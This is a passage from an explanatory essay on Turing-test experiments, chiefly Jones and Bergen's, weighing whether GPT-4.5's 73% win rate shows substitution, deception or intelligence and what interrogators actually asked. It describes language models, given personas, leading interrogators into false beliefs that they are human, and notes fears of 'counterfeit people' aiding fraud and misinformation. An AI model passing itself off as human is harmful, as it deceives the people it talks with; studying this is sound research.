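Jones and Bergen also describe the test as a measure of *substitution*, or whether a machine can take a person's place without anyone noticing. If people who are looking for a machine can't find it, people who aren't looking should do no better. The machine could therefore replace a stranger in a conversation of about the same length. This argument isn't about whether the machine has a mind. A test of substitution should resemble the situation in which the replacement would happen, so a one-witness test may be more suitable.

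A pass shows only that a machine can seem human in conversation. A machine that can pass for a customer service worker during five minutes of small talk might be useless at arranging a refund. Passing with strangers also doesn't show that a machine would pass with friends, since the friends in Wellyanto and colleagues' game had far more to compare the machine with.

*Deception* is slightly different because it requires a false belief. Suppose a machine wins exactly half its games because every interrogator is unsure and guesses. It can stand in for a person, but nobody has formed a false belief about it. Guessing alone can't explain GPT-4.5's 73% win rate. Interrogators were right in the other 27% of games, and even if all those verdicts were lucky guesses, unlucky guesses would account for only about another 27%. In the remaining 46%, something about the witnesses must have led the interrogator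 to choose the wrong one.

Jones and Bergen worry about machines that can pass as human, which they and others call "counterfeit people". Such machines could help fraudsters, spread misinformation or replace some of the company people get from one another. These concerns would be just as serious if Block were right and the machines had no intelligence.

### What interrogators asked, and why they decided

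The records of Jones and Bergen's games are most useful for choosing between these readings. Interrogators tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of the five-minute games. If that rate held for GPT-4.5 with a persona, they did so in about 30 of its 254 games. Most interrogators made small talk and judged witnesses by their style. This fits Jones and Bergen's reading well, since interrogators were comparing each witness with their idea of a person.

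Turing's argument gets much less support. Interrogators chose not to ask about chess or poetry. Turing could reply that they were free to, so the machine had to be ready for anything, but the results don't show whether it was ready for questions that nobody asked. With about four messages for each witness, even a determined interrogator could sample very few fields of human endeavour. Jones and Bergen say that the test should count as only one kind of evidence about intelligence, alongside benchmarks, which are narrower but can test reasoning directly.

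The students' games offer some evidence about group membership. The students could ask about campus slang or places to eat lunch, and most of them still picked GPT-4.5 as the human over a fellow student. But the researchers had given the model a list of current psychology courses, which supplied some of its local knowledge.

In judging whether a machine can substitute for a person, the interrogators' verdicts matter more than their reasons. An interrogator who writes "can just tell" and picks the machine counts as much as one who gives a careful explanation. In Finland, people who had looked for signs of a personal self or a body were less confident in their final verdicts than those who hadn't. Some of them may have been unsure rather than deceived, but being unsure is enough for substitution.

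Many interrogators asked about emotions, but none of these records is evidence of whether the machines feel anything, because a model trained on human writing could give a convincing answer either way.
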